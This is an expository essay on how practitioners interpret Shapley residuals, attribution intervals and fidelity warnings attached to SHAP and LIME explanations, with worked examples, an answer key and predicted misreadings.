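# Whether practitioners correctly interpret uncertainty and residual warnings on model explanations

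## Attribution values, their warnings and the question of comprehension

A prediction model takes a description of a case, such as a patient, a loan application or a house, and returns an estimate. Many models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by inspection, so researchers in explainable AI build tools that explain a single prediction after the model has made it. A common type of tool gives each input, or feature, an attribution value, which is a number for its contribution to that prediction. Software usually draws this value as a bar. Some tools add an explanation warning, a number, mark or sentence meant to show how far a user can rely on the bars. Practitioners, meaning people who use explanations at work, such as data scientists, clinicians or fraud analysts, must then interpret both the bars and the warning, and it is far from clear that they interpret either correctly.

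### Three bars for one house

In an invented example, a model estimates the price of a house at 390,000 euros, while its average estimate over all houses is 300,000. The explanation consists of three bars: +60,000 for floor area, +40,000 for the district and −10,000 for the age of the building. The average and the three bars add up exactly to the estimate.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, produces bars of this sort. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treats the features as the players. It starts from the average estimate, as if nothing were known about the house, then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each one moves the expected estimate. The size of a step can depend on the order. For example, a large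 floor area might add 40,000 euros while the district is unknown, but 80,000 once the house is known to be in an expensive district. SHAP therefore averages over every order.

| Order in which the features enter | Area adds (thousand euros) | District adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| area, district, age | 40 | 60 | −10 |
| area, age, district | 40 | 60 | −10 |
| age, area, district | 40 | 60 | −10 |
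| district, area, age | 80 | 20 | −10 |
| district, age, area | 80 | 20 | −10 |
| age, district, area | 80 | 20 | −10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 60 | 40 | −10 |

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Here area and district together add 40,000 more than the sum of their separate effects, and averaging assigns half of that to each. The chart shows only 60,000 for floor area, an amount that floor area did not add in any of the six orders.

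Three features can be ordered in six ways and ten in more than 3.6 million, so the versions of SHAP that work with any model estimate the average from a sample of orders. They also need a way to treat a feature as unknown, since most models cannot accept a missing value. KernelSHAP, one of these versions, replaces the unknown feature with values from other cases in the data and averages the resulting predictions.

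Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) had taken a different approach in *Why Should I Trust You?* with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of a case, gets the model's prediction for each, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a simple linear model with a limited number of features, minimizing the weighted squared differences between the two models' outputs. The coefficients become the bars. For the house, this means pricing perhaps several thousand altered copies and finding the linear model that best matches those prices. The linear model only has to be accurate for similar houses, and the original model may behave quite differently for others.

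Lundberg and Lee showed that both methods belong to one family, in which an explanation is a sum of feature effects, and that LIME's regression returns Shapley values when it uses particular weights. LIME's default weights do not produce Shapley values, so its bars may not add up to the prediction. A LIME chart can therefore support different conclusions from a Shapley value chart that looks the same.

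### Why anyone would attach a warning

A bar marked +60,000 looks like a measurement, but it doesn't show whether a second run of the software would return the same figure. In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) explained one case from COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants, first with 100 altered copies and then with 2,000. LIME gave contradictory results. Their own variant of LIME draws an attribution interval, a range around each attribution value. With 100 copies, the intervals overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000, they were narrow enough to rank being female first. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) had already argued that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

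A bar can also be the same on every run and still leave out what matters. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) constructs an admissions rule that uses only gender and department, admitting men to one department and everyone else to the other. The rule rejects a woman who applies to the first department. If both genders and both departments are equally common, her gender raises her expected score by one point when the department is unknown and lowers it by one point when the department is known, so the average is zero. The same happens with the department, so the chart shows two bars of zero even though the rule would have admitted her had she been a man.

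The bars can also misdescribe the model. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, conceded that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it. They suggested estimating the explanation's faithfulness and showing users this fidelity score as a warning. SHAP has a related weakness. KernelSHAP fills in unknown features with values from other houses, so the model may have to price a house of 40 square metres with nine bedrooms. The bars then partly reflect what the model does with houses that do not exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how other researchers exploited this with a model that discriminated on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so that the explanation made it look fair.

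### The question that the 2021 paper left open

The 2021 paper proposed the Shapley residual, which measures the part of a feature's effect that its Shapley value leaves out because the effect depends on other features. In the admissions case, the residuals are not zero, so they would flag the two empty bars. The abstract describes residuals as "a warning to practitioners" against overestimating how much insight Shapley values give them into a model.

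The paper's evidence consists of mathematics and computed examples, with no human participants. Kumar and colleagues wrote in their limitations section that the meaning of the residuals "may be hard for practitioners to understand", that misinterpreting them could have unanticipated negative consequences, and that only a study with people could establish whether residuals help anyone make better decisions about a model.

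They had reason to worry, because the 2020 paper had already cited interviews and a survey in which many data scientists did not accurately understand what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. A residual qualifies a Shapley value, so someone who misunderstands the value is unlikely to understand the residual, and may do worse with both numbers than with the value alone. That last possibility is conjecture, and few studies address it. *Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review, still noted a lack of research on how people perceive explanations presented with their uncertainty.

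### Doubt about the price and doubt about the bars

Part of the difficulty is that "uncertainty" can refer to the prediction or to its explanation. The range of 350,000 to 430,000 euros around the house estimate applies to the price, while the range of 45,000 to 75,000 around the area bar applies to the explanation. Either range can be wide while the other is narrow. LIME may explain a confident estimate differently on each run if it uses too few altered copies, and software may compute the bars exactly for an estimate that is little better than a guess.

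The causes overlap, though. *Uncertainty in XAI* traces the uncertainty of an explanation to the input, the model and the explanation method. If the surveyor measured the floor badly, or if the training data would have supported a rather different model, both the price and the bars are in doubt. Randomness in the explanation method affects only the bars. The two kinds of range differ in the quantity they surround, and a reader has to get this from the label or the layout.

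Chart layouts can make it hard to tell the uncertainty of a prediction from the uncertainty of its feature weights. The review reproduces a chart from a method named Calibrated Explanations that shows both in the same plot, the first as a light grey band and the second as pale extensions on the bars. Readers could also mistake a further type of chart for either of these. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) assigns each feature a share of the prediction's uncertainty. In a chart of these shares, a long bar for the age of the house would mean that age accounts for much of the uncertainty in the price estimate, not that age moves the price a great deal or that its attribution value is unreliable.

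### Reading, inferring and acting

Suppose an estate agent sees a "high residual" mark beside the area bar. First she has to read the display and see that the mark applies to area rather than to the price, and that it indicates a high value rather than a low one. Next she has to infer that the effect of area in this model depends on something else about the house, without concluding that the estimate of 390,000 is unreliable or that the true bar is shorter. An answer key lists the conclusions that an explanation and its warning do and do not support. Finally she has to act, for instance by checking how the estimate responds to extra floor space in this district before she advises the owner to build an extension.

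A person can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. Kumar and colleagues (2020) give a model with a single input x, whose output is 2 − (x − 1)². The average x and the average output are both 0. When x = 1, the output is 2, so the Shapley value of x is +2. A reader can easily interpret this value correctly and then conclude that a higher x would raise the output. But the output is already at its maximum, and any change to x lowers it. The reader has made an interventional reading, treating an attribution value as a forecast of what happens when the feature changes, and here that reading fails. A Shapley residual would not have helped, since a model with one feature has no interactions and its residual is zero. An answer key therefore has to cover the absence of a warning as well as its presence.

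*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides the first two steps more finely. In its model of how people understand explanations, a user perceives the elements of a display, mentally processes their content, and then interprets them using knowledge of the subject. The model does not include action. The paper uses "comprehension" only for the second stage, but a test of warnings needs a wider sense of the word, in which comprehending a warning means drawing the conclusions in the answer key and rejecting the others.

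Studies should measure action separately from comprehension, because people can act well without understanding a warning. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant ward managers, forecasts of care demand and staff absences. Shaded bands marked the uncertainty, and an information button explained that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. The researchers asked which days needed a change to the shift plan and scored the answers with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named days and reaches 1 for a perfect answer. With the bands displayed, the average score was 0.94. When the researchers asked which days had the highest or lowest uncertainty, average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.50. A separate panel highlighted the days that needed action, so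 staff could find them without looking at the bands. The sample was small, and the bands showed uncertainty in the forecast, not in an explanation of it. Even so, if the researchers had asked only about action, they would not have seen that staff were misreading the bands.

### Who takes part, and what they answer

Much of the research on explanations measures something other than comprehension, usually trust. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguished trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed, but neither kind of trust implies that a person understands the explanation. An agent may trust the house-price model while misreading every bar, or may stop trusting it because they read the bars correctly.

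Satisfaction is no better as a substitute for measuring comprehension. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) surveyed 37 practitioners about SHAP-style highlights on the inputs of a language model that writes and summarises code. Among other things, it asked how far the highlighting had helped them understand the output. The answers are useful to the tool's designers, but a person who has misunderstood a highlight can sincerely report that it helped. Self-reports and performance differed in the study by Labarta and colleagues, where 455 participants answered questions about image heatmaps with an average accuracy of 0.51 and an average confidence of 73 per cent. Designers also cannot infer comprehension from the technical quality of an explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the step from a correct explanation to human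 understanding as "largely untested".

The choice of participants also affects what a study can show. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) recruited German speakers through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, paid them six euros for about half an hour, and kept 196 usable records. Lay participants are easier to recruit in large numbers than hospital staff, and they can reveal that a colour scale is illegible or a sentence ambiguous. They are weaker evidence about what practitioners infer from a chart, because that depends on knowledge of the subject and of the method behind the chart. Practitioners do not always do better, however. A newcomer may read the caption, while a data scientist who has misunderstood SHAP's bars for years brings the same misunderstanding to the warning.

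## What a Shapley residual tells the reader

Judging whether a practitioner has misread a Shapley residual requires a standard for reading it correctly, and that standard has to come from how Kumar and colleagues compute it. A residual printed beside a bar looks like a margin of error, but it is calculated quite differently.

### From features to a game on a cube

A cooperative game assigns a payoff to every group of players, which here are features. The payoff of a group S, written v(S), is the expected output when the features in S are known, minus the average output. It is therefore zero when no features are known, and the prediction minus the average when all of them are. For the invented house, in thousands of euros, v is 40 for area alone, 20 for the district alone and 100 for the two together.

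Three features form eight groups (counting the empty one), which fit on the corners of a cube. Each edge of the cube joins two groups that differ by one feature. Stern and Tettenhorst (2017), in *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game*, used this picture to derive the Shapley value in a new way. They treat v as a height at each corner. The gradient, ∇v, lists the change in height along every edge, which is what a feature adds when it joins a particular group:

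∇v(S, S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The partial gradient of feature i, written ∇ᵢv, equals these changes on the edges where i joins and zero on all the others. With more than three features, the cube becomes a hypercube, but the definitions stay the same.

If feature i adds the same amount to every group, one number describes its contribution completely. Otherwise, ∇ᵢv cannot be the gradient of any game. For a game on a cube, the changes along every route from the empty corner to the full one must add up to the same total. But the total of ∇ᵢv along a route is the amount i adds when the features join in that order, and this amount differs between routes.

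Stern and Tettenhorst therefore look for the nearest game that does exist. They choose the game vᵢ, with vᵢ(∅) = 0, whose gradient has the smallest sum of squared differences from ∇ᵢv over all the edges. This is a least-squares projection, the same operation as fitting a straight line to scattered points. They prove that the height of vᵢ at the full corner is exactly the Shapley value of feature i. Kumar and colleagues then keep what the fit leaves over and call it the Shapley residual:

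rᵢ = ∇ᵢv − ∇vᵢ

The residual has one number for every edge. For any order of adding features, the numbers along that path sum to what feature i adds in that order minus its Shapley value. These differences average to zero over all orders, so the bar does not show them.

### Three equal bars

The paper's running example is the model f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, which predicts 3 for the input (1, 1, 1). The features are independent and have a mean of zero, so the average output is also zero. When either x₂ or x₃ is unknown, the term 2x₂x₃ contributes zero on average.

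| Features already known | v before x₂ joins | v after x₂ joins | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In three of the six orders, x₂ enters before x₃ and adds 0, and in the other three it enters after x₃ and adds 2. Its Shapley value is the average, 1, and by symmetry so is that of x₃. The value for x₁ is also 1, because x₁ adds 1 to every group. The chart therefore has three equal bars, as it would for the simpler model x₁ + x₂ + x₃. But in the model with the product, raising x₂ from 1 to 2 raises the output by 2, while the same change in x₁ raises it by only 1.

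We need the nearest game v₂ to find the residual of x₂. Because x₁ doesn't affect what x₂ adds, we can calculate v₂ on one face of the cube. The least-squares solution gives v₂ a height of 0.5 when only x₂ is known, −0.5 when only x₃ is known, and 1 when both are.

| Edge | ∇₂v | ∇v₂ | Residual r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ joins the empty group | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₂ joins x₃ | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| x₃ joins the empty group | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
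| x₃ joins x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When x₂ enters first and x₃ second, x₂ adds 0, which is 1 less than its bar, so the residual entries add up to −1. In the opposite order, x₂ adds 2, so they add up to +1. The same four entries appear on the opposite face of the cube, where x₁ is known, and the entries on the edges between the two faces are zero.

The residual of x₁ is zero on every edge. The residual of x₃ is the negative of the residual of x₂, so the two sum to zero. Kumar and colleagues define this sum as the residual of the pair, and a value of zero means that x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other. An analyst could find a feature's partners by searching for groups whose residual is zero, though the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features.

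### One number beside the bar

A list of edge entries won't fit beside a bar, so Kumar and colleagues report a scaled norm. The norm of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The residual of x₂ has eight entries of plus or minus 0.5, so its norm is √2, or about 1.41. They divide this by "the norm of the discrete gradient vector" but do not write out the formula.

This wording leaves some doubt about the denominator. Elsewhere the paper calls ∇ the "discrete gradient" and ∇ᵢ the "partial gradient", so a literal reader would divide by the norm of ∇v, which covers the changes in all the features. That norm is √20, which gives x₂ a score of 0.32. Dividing by the norm of ∇₂v, which is √8, gives 0.5. x₁ scores zero either way.

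The choice of divisor also affects how features compare. In the house example, area and district share a single interaction. Both score 0.18 if we divide by ∇v, but area scores 0.22 and district 0.32 if we divide by each feature's own partial gradient. Age scores zero under both rules.

Both scales have a maximum below 1, though a reader would expect them to reach it. The definitions limit a score based on ∇v to at most 0.5, however many features the model has. A score based on the feature's own partial gradient can reach at most 0.71 with two features and 0.82 with three, and this maximum approaches 1 as features are added. A residual of 0.5 might therefore be the largest possible value or a middling one, depending on the denominator, which the display may not show.

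The size of a residual also depends partly on a convention, which is to count every edge equally in the least-squares fit. Stern and Tettenhorst show that other symmetric weightings produce different component games but the same Shapley values. In their example, one player has a left-hand glove, two players have a right-hand glove each, and a pair sells for 1. The left-glove owner's Shapley value is 2/3 under both of the symmetric weightings they try, but the value of that player's component game when the player is alone changes from 5/12 to 16/31, and the residual changes with it.

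### Bars near zero

The admissions rule from the 2021 paper is f(g, d) = g + d − 2dg, where g is 1 for a woman and −1 for a man, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A score above zero means admission. The rejected woman applies to department 1 and scores 0, and the bar for her gender is empty because the two effects of gender cancel. Her scaled residual is 0.71 if we divide by the partial gradient and 0.5 if we divide by ∇v. Each value is the maximum under its scaling for a model with two features.

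The rule also rejects a man who applies to department −1, with a score of −4. His gender adds −1 while the department is unknown and −3 once it is known, which gives a bar of −2. Before scaling, his residual has the same norm as hers. After division by the partial gradient, it is only 0.32, because the effects of his gender are larger overall and both negative. A high scaled residual can therefore reflect a strong interaction or a weak total effect, and the number alone does not show which.

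Kumar and colleagues found a similar cancellation in real data. They trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office room was occupied from the light level and the hour. Its ROC-AUC on test data was 0.991, where 1 means the model ranks every positive case above every negative one. They computed Shapley values and residuals for 1,000 test cases and found a cluster in which light had a Shapley value close to zero but a high residual.

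One case in the cluster has a light level of 320 and an hour of 10. The average predicted probability of occupancy is 0.24. Knowing the light level first raises it to 0.40, a change of +0.16. If the hour is known first, the expected probability is 0.25, and adding the light level lowers it to 0.01, a change of −0.24. The Shapley value of light is the average of the two changes, −0.04. (The paper's text gives the final prediction as 0.25, but its diagram gives 0.01, and only 0.01 fits these changes.) An analyst who ranked features by bar length would put light last, although it moves the estimate substantially in either order. The residual, scaled by dividing it by the partial gradient, is 0.69, just under the maximum for two features.

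### What changes with the version of SHAP

v(S) depends on how the software treats the features outside S. Interventional SHAP, the version KernelSHAP uses, fills them in from other cases without regard to the known values. Conditional SHAP averages over the values they tend to take given the known ones, so learning that a house is large also raises the expected number of bedrooms. The two versions agree when the features are independent, but otherwise the same residual supports different conclusions depending on which version is used.

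For interventional SHAP, Kumar and colleagues prove that a feature's residual is zero whenever the model is a sum of two parts, one using only that feature and the other using only the rest. A residual above zero therefore shows that the feature interacts with at least one other in the model. The proof for conditional SHAP also assumes that the feature is independent of the others in the data. Without that independence, the residual can be above zero even when the model contains no interaction.

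One example is the model 3x₁ + x₂, whose features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation α. At the input (1, 1), interventional SHAP gives bars of 3 and 1 with no residuals, whatever the correlation. Conditional SHAP gives bars of 3 − α and 1 + α, and if α is positive, both residuals have an unscaled norm of 2α. If α is 0.5, x₁ adds 3.5 when x₂ is unknown, because x₁ also carries information about x₂, but only 1.5 when x₂ is known. As α approaches 1, both bars approach 2, even though the model gives x₁ three times the weight of x₂.

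In this example, the residual usefully signals that the bars differ from the model's weights. A reader would be wrong to conclude from it that the model multiplies x₁ by x₂ or combines them in some other way. The residual also can't show what would happen if someone changed x₁ in the world, because that depends on why the two features move together. Kumar and colleagues argued in 2020 that fixing Shapley-based importance measures involves causal reasoning.

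A chart labelled "SHAP" may show either conditional or interventional values. The original definition of SHAP values uses conditional expectations, while KernelSHAP computes the interventional kind. Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024), in *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, call the conditional version "observational". Anyone who adds a residual to a bar should state whether it concerns the model alone or the data as well.

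### The cost of computing it

Computing an exact residual requires v at every corner of the hypercube, and each extra feature doubles the number of corners. Kumar and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, or about a million to a billion values. Ordinary SHAP software avoids this by evaluating only some groups of features. Kumar and colleagues offered no similar shortcut for residuals, but hoped later work would find a quick way to tell whether a particular residual is zero. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren and Hahn, 2022) attributes the difficulties of approximating SHAP itself largely to the number of terms, which also doubles with each feature, and to the choice of feature distribution.

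Language models are far beyond this limit. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, analysed sentences of up to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). A 50-token sentence would have about a million billion groups. They call exact residuals "prohibitively expensive" and use a pairwise measure based on the Shapley–Taylor interaction index. For two tokens, it needs four model outputs: with the complete input, without the first token, without the second, and without either. If the effects of removing the tokens add up, the four outputs cancel and the measure is zero.

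A pairwise score is a good substitute for the residual for some purposes, such as Singhvi and colleagues' study of how models handle idioms, syntax, speech sounds and the edges of objects in images. As a warning on a feature's bar, though, it supports different conclusions. It identifies two features that interact, which the norm of a residual does not, but a zero for one pair doesn't show that a feature acts independently of all the others. Kumar and colleagues make the related point that the Shapley–Taylor index for a pair can be zero even though the two features interact once a third is present. A designer who replaces the residual with a pairwise score therefore has to rewrite the accompanying explanation.

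### The answer key

Kumar and colleagues advise that a Shapley value with a large residual "should be taken with skepticism", because the importance is not due only to the variable on its own. That reason is more useful for an answer key than the advice, because a reader can be sceptical about the wrong thing. They set no threshold for "large". The key below assumes that the software has computed the residual exactly and that it is well above zero.

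| Conclusion a reader might draw | Interventional SHAP | Conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| The bar averages contributions that differ according to which other features are known | Supported | Supported |
| The model combines this feature with at least one other | Supported | Not supported: correlation in the data is enough |
| This feature is correlated with others in the data | Not supported | Not supported: an interaction in the model is enough |
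| The bar alone shows what changing the feature would do | Not supported | Not supported |
| The bar would come out differently on another run | Not supported | Not supported |
| The true bar is longer, or shorter | Not supported | Not supported |
| The prediction is wrong or uncertain | Not supported | Not supported |
| The feature matters little | Not supported | Not supported |

A Shapley residual reflects interaction between features and is not a standard error. Someone who treats the 0.5 for x₂ as a margin around its bar of 1 gets a range from 0.5 to 1.5, but x₂ always adds either 0 or 2, both outside that range. An attribution interval that reflects random sampling narrows as the software draws more samples, whereas an estimated residual would only settle on its exact value, which stays above zero as long as the interaction is there.

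The bar and the scaled residual also don't show whether features reinforce each other or make each other redundant. Suppose x₂ added 2 without x₃ and 0 with it, as happens when two features carry the same information and either one is enough. The bar would still be 1, and the scaled residual would not change. To tell the two cases apart, a reader has to run the model on several combinations of values.

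The office model ranked test cases almost perfectly but still produced high residuals. A strong interaction may be what makes a model accurate.

A residual of zero also needs explaining. Readers can conclude from it that, for this case, the feature adds the same amount whichever other features are known, but not that the model is free of interactions. If x₃ in the running example is 0 instead of 1, the residuals of x₂ and x₃ are both zero, although the formula still multiplies x₂ by x₃ and x₂ becomes important as soon as x₃ changes. A residual of zero also doesn't justify an interventional reading, as the one-feature model in the previous section showed.

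### Misreadings to expect

The following predictions are based on how the Shapley residual is calculated and the words people use to introduce it. No published study appears to have tested the residual itself with readers.

- Readers will take the residual for a margin of error. They will add it to the bar and subtract it, or run the software for longer in the hope of shrinking it.
- Readers will transfer the doubt from the bar to the prediction, and reject an estimate that the model has every reason to make.
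- Readers will treat a high residual as a reason to ignore the feature. The software company Arthur, in a blog post that explains residuals through the scores of a pub quiz team, concludes that they help identify "which insights stemming from Shapley values are worth trusting". But a feature with an untrustworthy bar may be the one that most needs attention, as light was in the office.
- Readers will judge the scaled norm as a mark out of 1 and consider 0.5 moderate, even where it is the maximum.
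- Readers will take a zero as permission to use the bar as a forecast.

*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) offers some indirect support for the prediction about scale. Eight participants who used SHAP reported that the plots' inconsistent scaling had fooled them and that they needed extra time to find the real contributions. The software drew long bars even when every feature contributed little. Readers could make the same mistake with a scaled residual, because a small effect that varies with the other features can score higher than a large one that varies by the same amount.

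The closest evidence on how people read interactions comes from a different display. *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that plots a model's average prediction against one feature, such as bicycle rentals by hour, and redraws the curve as the user adds conditions, such as weekends and then winter. An optional view splits the effect of each new condition into a main effect, which moves the whole curve up or down by a constant, and an interaction, which is the remaining gap. A Shapley residual isolates something similar, but for a single feature and without a curve.

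Five machine-learning experts who knew SHAP well tried the tool, with the researchers guiding them through its functions. All five struggled with the interaction view. Three eventually felt they understood it, but this self-report doesn't show that they did. Another view shaded the standard deviation around the average curve, and one participant initially mistook the shading for the uncertainty of the model's prediction.

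Five people are too few to show how common either difficulty is. A single number may be easier to read than a shaded gap between two curves, but it leaves out the gap's direction and size, which the experts could see.

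## What intervals, fidelity scores and error terms tell the reader

Some explanation software prints a margin of error, which is different from a Shapley residual. Suppose a model estimates the chance that an industrial pump will fail within a month, and the chart for one pump shows +2.0 ± 0.8 percentage points for bearing temperature. The maintenance engineer can see that the value might be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8, but not why. The software may have tried too few altered copies of the pump's data, the training records may be consistent with several different models, or the thermometer may be inaccurate. Depending on the cause, she should run the software for longer, collect more records or buy a better thermometer. If she guesses wrong, she may spend the money without narrowing the interval.

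### Too few altered copies

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, the methods that Slack and colleagues built on LIME and KernelSHAP, estimate how far the bar depends on the random choice of altered copies. They describe the model's output y for an altered copy z as

y = φ·z + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z))

Here φ is the list of attribution values, ε is the amount by which the linear explanation misses the model's output, and π(z) is how close the copy is to the original case. The explanation may miss by more on distant copies than on close ones.

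1. Fit the weighted linear model. With the same copies and weights, its coefficients are the bars that LIME or KernelSHAP would draw.
2. Measure how badly the linear model fits the copies, as an average weighted squared error, s².
3. Combine s² with the number and spread of the copies to obtain a probability distribution for φ.
4. Draw many values from this distribution and mark the range that holds 95 per cent of them.

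The error term ε arises because a linear explanation cannot match the prediction model exactly. It is not noise in the usual sense, since the model always returns the same output for the same copy. Each run draws different copies, so the misfit changes the fitted line slightly and the bar moves.

More copies narrow the interval, but halving it takes four times as many. Slack and colleagues derive a formula for the total number needed, N = 4s² / (π̄ × (W/1.96)²), where π̄ is the average closeness of the copies. W in this formula is 1.96 standard deviations, the number after the ± sign, although they call it the width of the 95 per cent interval, which is twice as large. If s² is 10 and π̄ is 0.5, the pump's ±0.8 takes about 480 copies and ±0.4 takes about 1,920. For images of the handwritten digit 4, the additional copies needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 for the loosest target, and up to 20,000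 for tighter ones. Software that uses a fixed number of copies will therefore produce much wider intervals for some cases than for others.

Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 copies and checking how often they contained the bar that the same method produced from 10,000. Depending on the data set, BayesLIME's 95 per cent intervals contained that bar 91.4 to 97.2 per cent of the time, and BayesSHAP's 87.9 to 98.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the interval predicts where the bar would end up with more copies. The test doesn't show whether the bar describes the model well, because the benchmark came from the same kind of linear fit.

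Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, measured the same kind of variation by running the explanation software repeatedly, and deliberately excluded uncertainty in the prediction model. For LIME on a diabetes data set, they report a standard deviation of 0.014 and a confidence interval 0.005 wide. The interval width is what the usual formula gives for the average of 100 runs. A person who has run LIME once needs the standard deviation, but either figure could appear after a ± sign. Madaan and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the size of a bar and its variation across runs, so readers can't assume that the longest bar is the most stable.

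### Several models that fit the records

If bearing temperature and vibration rise together in the training records, one model could rely on temperature and another on vibration, and both could predict failures about equally well. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) constructs intervals meant to contain a feature's attribution value under the best possible model, the one with the lowest expected error on all pumps and not just those in the records. Nobody has that model, so the paper offers several ways to bound the value.

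One method collects every model in a chosen family whose training error is within a set margin of the lowest found. It searches these models for the smallest and largest attribution values by training models to push the value down or up while keeping the error low. An interval from 1.2 to 2.8 for temperature would mean that models in the collection give it attribution values anywhere in that range.

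Their conformal method simulates the training process instead.

1. Train a model on the real records and compute its bar, here +2.0.
2. Draw a model at random from a prior, a distribution that expresses which models are plausible before anyone has seen the data, and compute its bar.
3. Use the drawn model to generate new outcomes for the real pumps, and train another model on those outcomes.
4. Record the distance between the drawn model's bar and the newly trained model's bar.
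5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a hundred times and, for a 95 per cent interval, take the 96th smallest distance.

If that distance is 0.8, the chart shows +2.0 ± 0.8. The interval reflects how far off training was from the correct bar in simulations where that bar was known.

A third method, for Bayesian models, samples models from the posterior (the prior updated with the data) and takes the range of their bars. Marx and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data with three features, two of them almost perfectly correlated. They also tried a naive interval built from the explanations of 100 fitted models.

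| Method | Intervals containing the right value (target 95%) | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 51% | 0.25 |
| Models with near-lowest error | 100% | 3.93 |
| Conformal | 96% | 1.05 |
| Bayesian | 95% | 0.97 |

The naive intervals were the narrowest and contained the right value only half the time. When the researchers gave the Bayesian method a prior centred in the wrong place, its coverage fell to 75 per cent, while the conformal method's rose to 99 per cent. People choosing a prior for a large neural network have little to guide them, and a reader who sees only ±0.8 can't tell how much the interval depends on the prior.

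More training data narrows these intervals. For models that recognise handwritten digits, the uncertainty fell quickly between 10 and 1,000 training images and became negligible at 10,000. Running the explanation software for longer would not have reduced this uncertainty.

Whether the interval matters depends on the reader's question. Marx and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world. If the engineer wants to know why the software flagged this pump, the bar can be exactly right for the model in use, however wide the interval is. If she wants to know how temperature relates to pump failure in general, the interval is relevant, but it doesn't show that cooling the bearing would prevent a failure. Marx and colleagues caution that even an explanation of the true data-generating process does not in general have causal implications.

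*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcomes and usually remains. The method rejects an explanation when the prediction's epistemic uncertainty is high, on the grounds that the model has seen too few similar cases for the explanation to be relevant. The software computes this warning about the explanation from uncertainty about the prediction, so a reader who connects the two is right in this case.

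### An inaccurate thermometer

An interval can also show how measurement error affects the bar. The software samples plausible true temperatures around the reading, recomputes the bar for each with the same model, and marks the range that contains 95 per cent of the results. If the model adds 0.4 percentage points of risk for every degree, this pump, which reads 70 degrees against an average of 65, gets a bar of 0.4 × 5 = +2.0 points. A thermometer accurate to ±2 degrees gives that bar an interval of ±0.8 points, and one accurate to ±1 degree gives ±0.4.

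Neither extra copies nor extra training records would make the thermometer more accurate. LIME can fit a linear model almost perfectly, so BayesLIME's interval for the same bar would be close to zero. That interval leaves out the thermometer's error and any doubt about whether 0.4 points per degree is right.

Measurement error also affects the prediction. If the true temperature is 72 degrees, the bar should be +2.8 and the estimated risk should be 0.8 points higher. Here too, a reader who doubts the bar is right to doubt the prediction.

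All of these causes may affect the same chart. If each contributed an independent ±0.8, the combined range would be about ±1.4, but software that accounts for only one cause would show ±0.8.

Labels can add to the confusion because researchers use the same words for different causes. *Uncertainty in XAI* calls an explanation stable if repeated runs on the same input agree, and robust if small changes to the input make little difference. Slack and colleagues call an explanation unstable if small changes to the input alter it, and inconsistent if repeated runs disagree. Marx and colleagues use "inconsistent" for explanations that differ because of randomness in training the model. An "unstable explanation" label could therefore lead the engineer to check the software settings if the designer followed *Uncertainty in XAI*, or the thermometer if the designer followed Slack and colleagues.

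### Fidelity scores and narrow intervals

An explanation can have narrow intervals and still be unfaithful to the model. Slack and colleagues prove that, as the number of altered copies grows, the uncertainty of the bars shrinks to zero while the uncertainty of the error term settles at the bias of the linear explanation. Adding copies cannot remove this bias, because it comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

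For example, suppose a model with one input x outputs x², and we explain its output at x = 0 by fitting a line to equally weighted altered copies spread evenly between −1 and 1. The outputs rise equally on both sides, so the best-fitting line is flat. A hundred copies give a slope of about 0 ± 0.10, and ten thousand give about 0 ± 0.01. Moving x to either end of the range raises the output from 0 to 1, even though the second interval looks like strong evidence that x does not matter.

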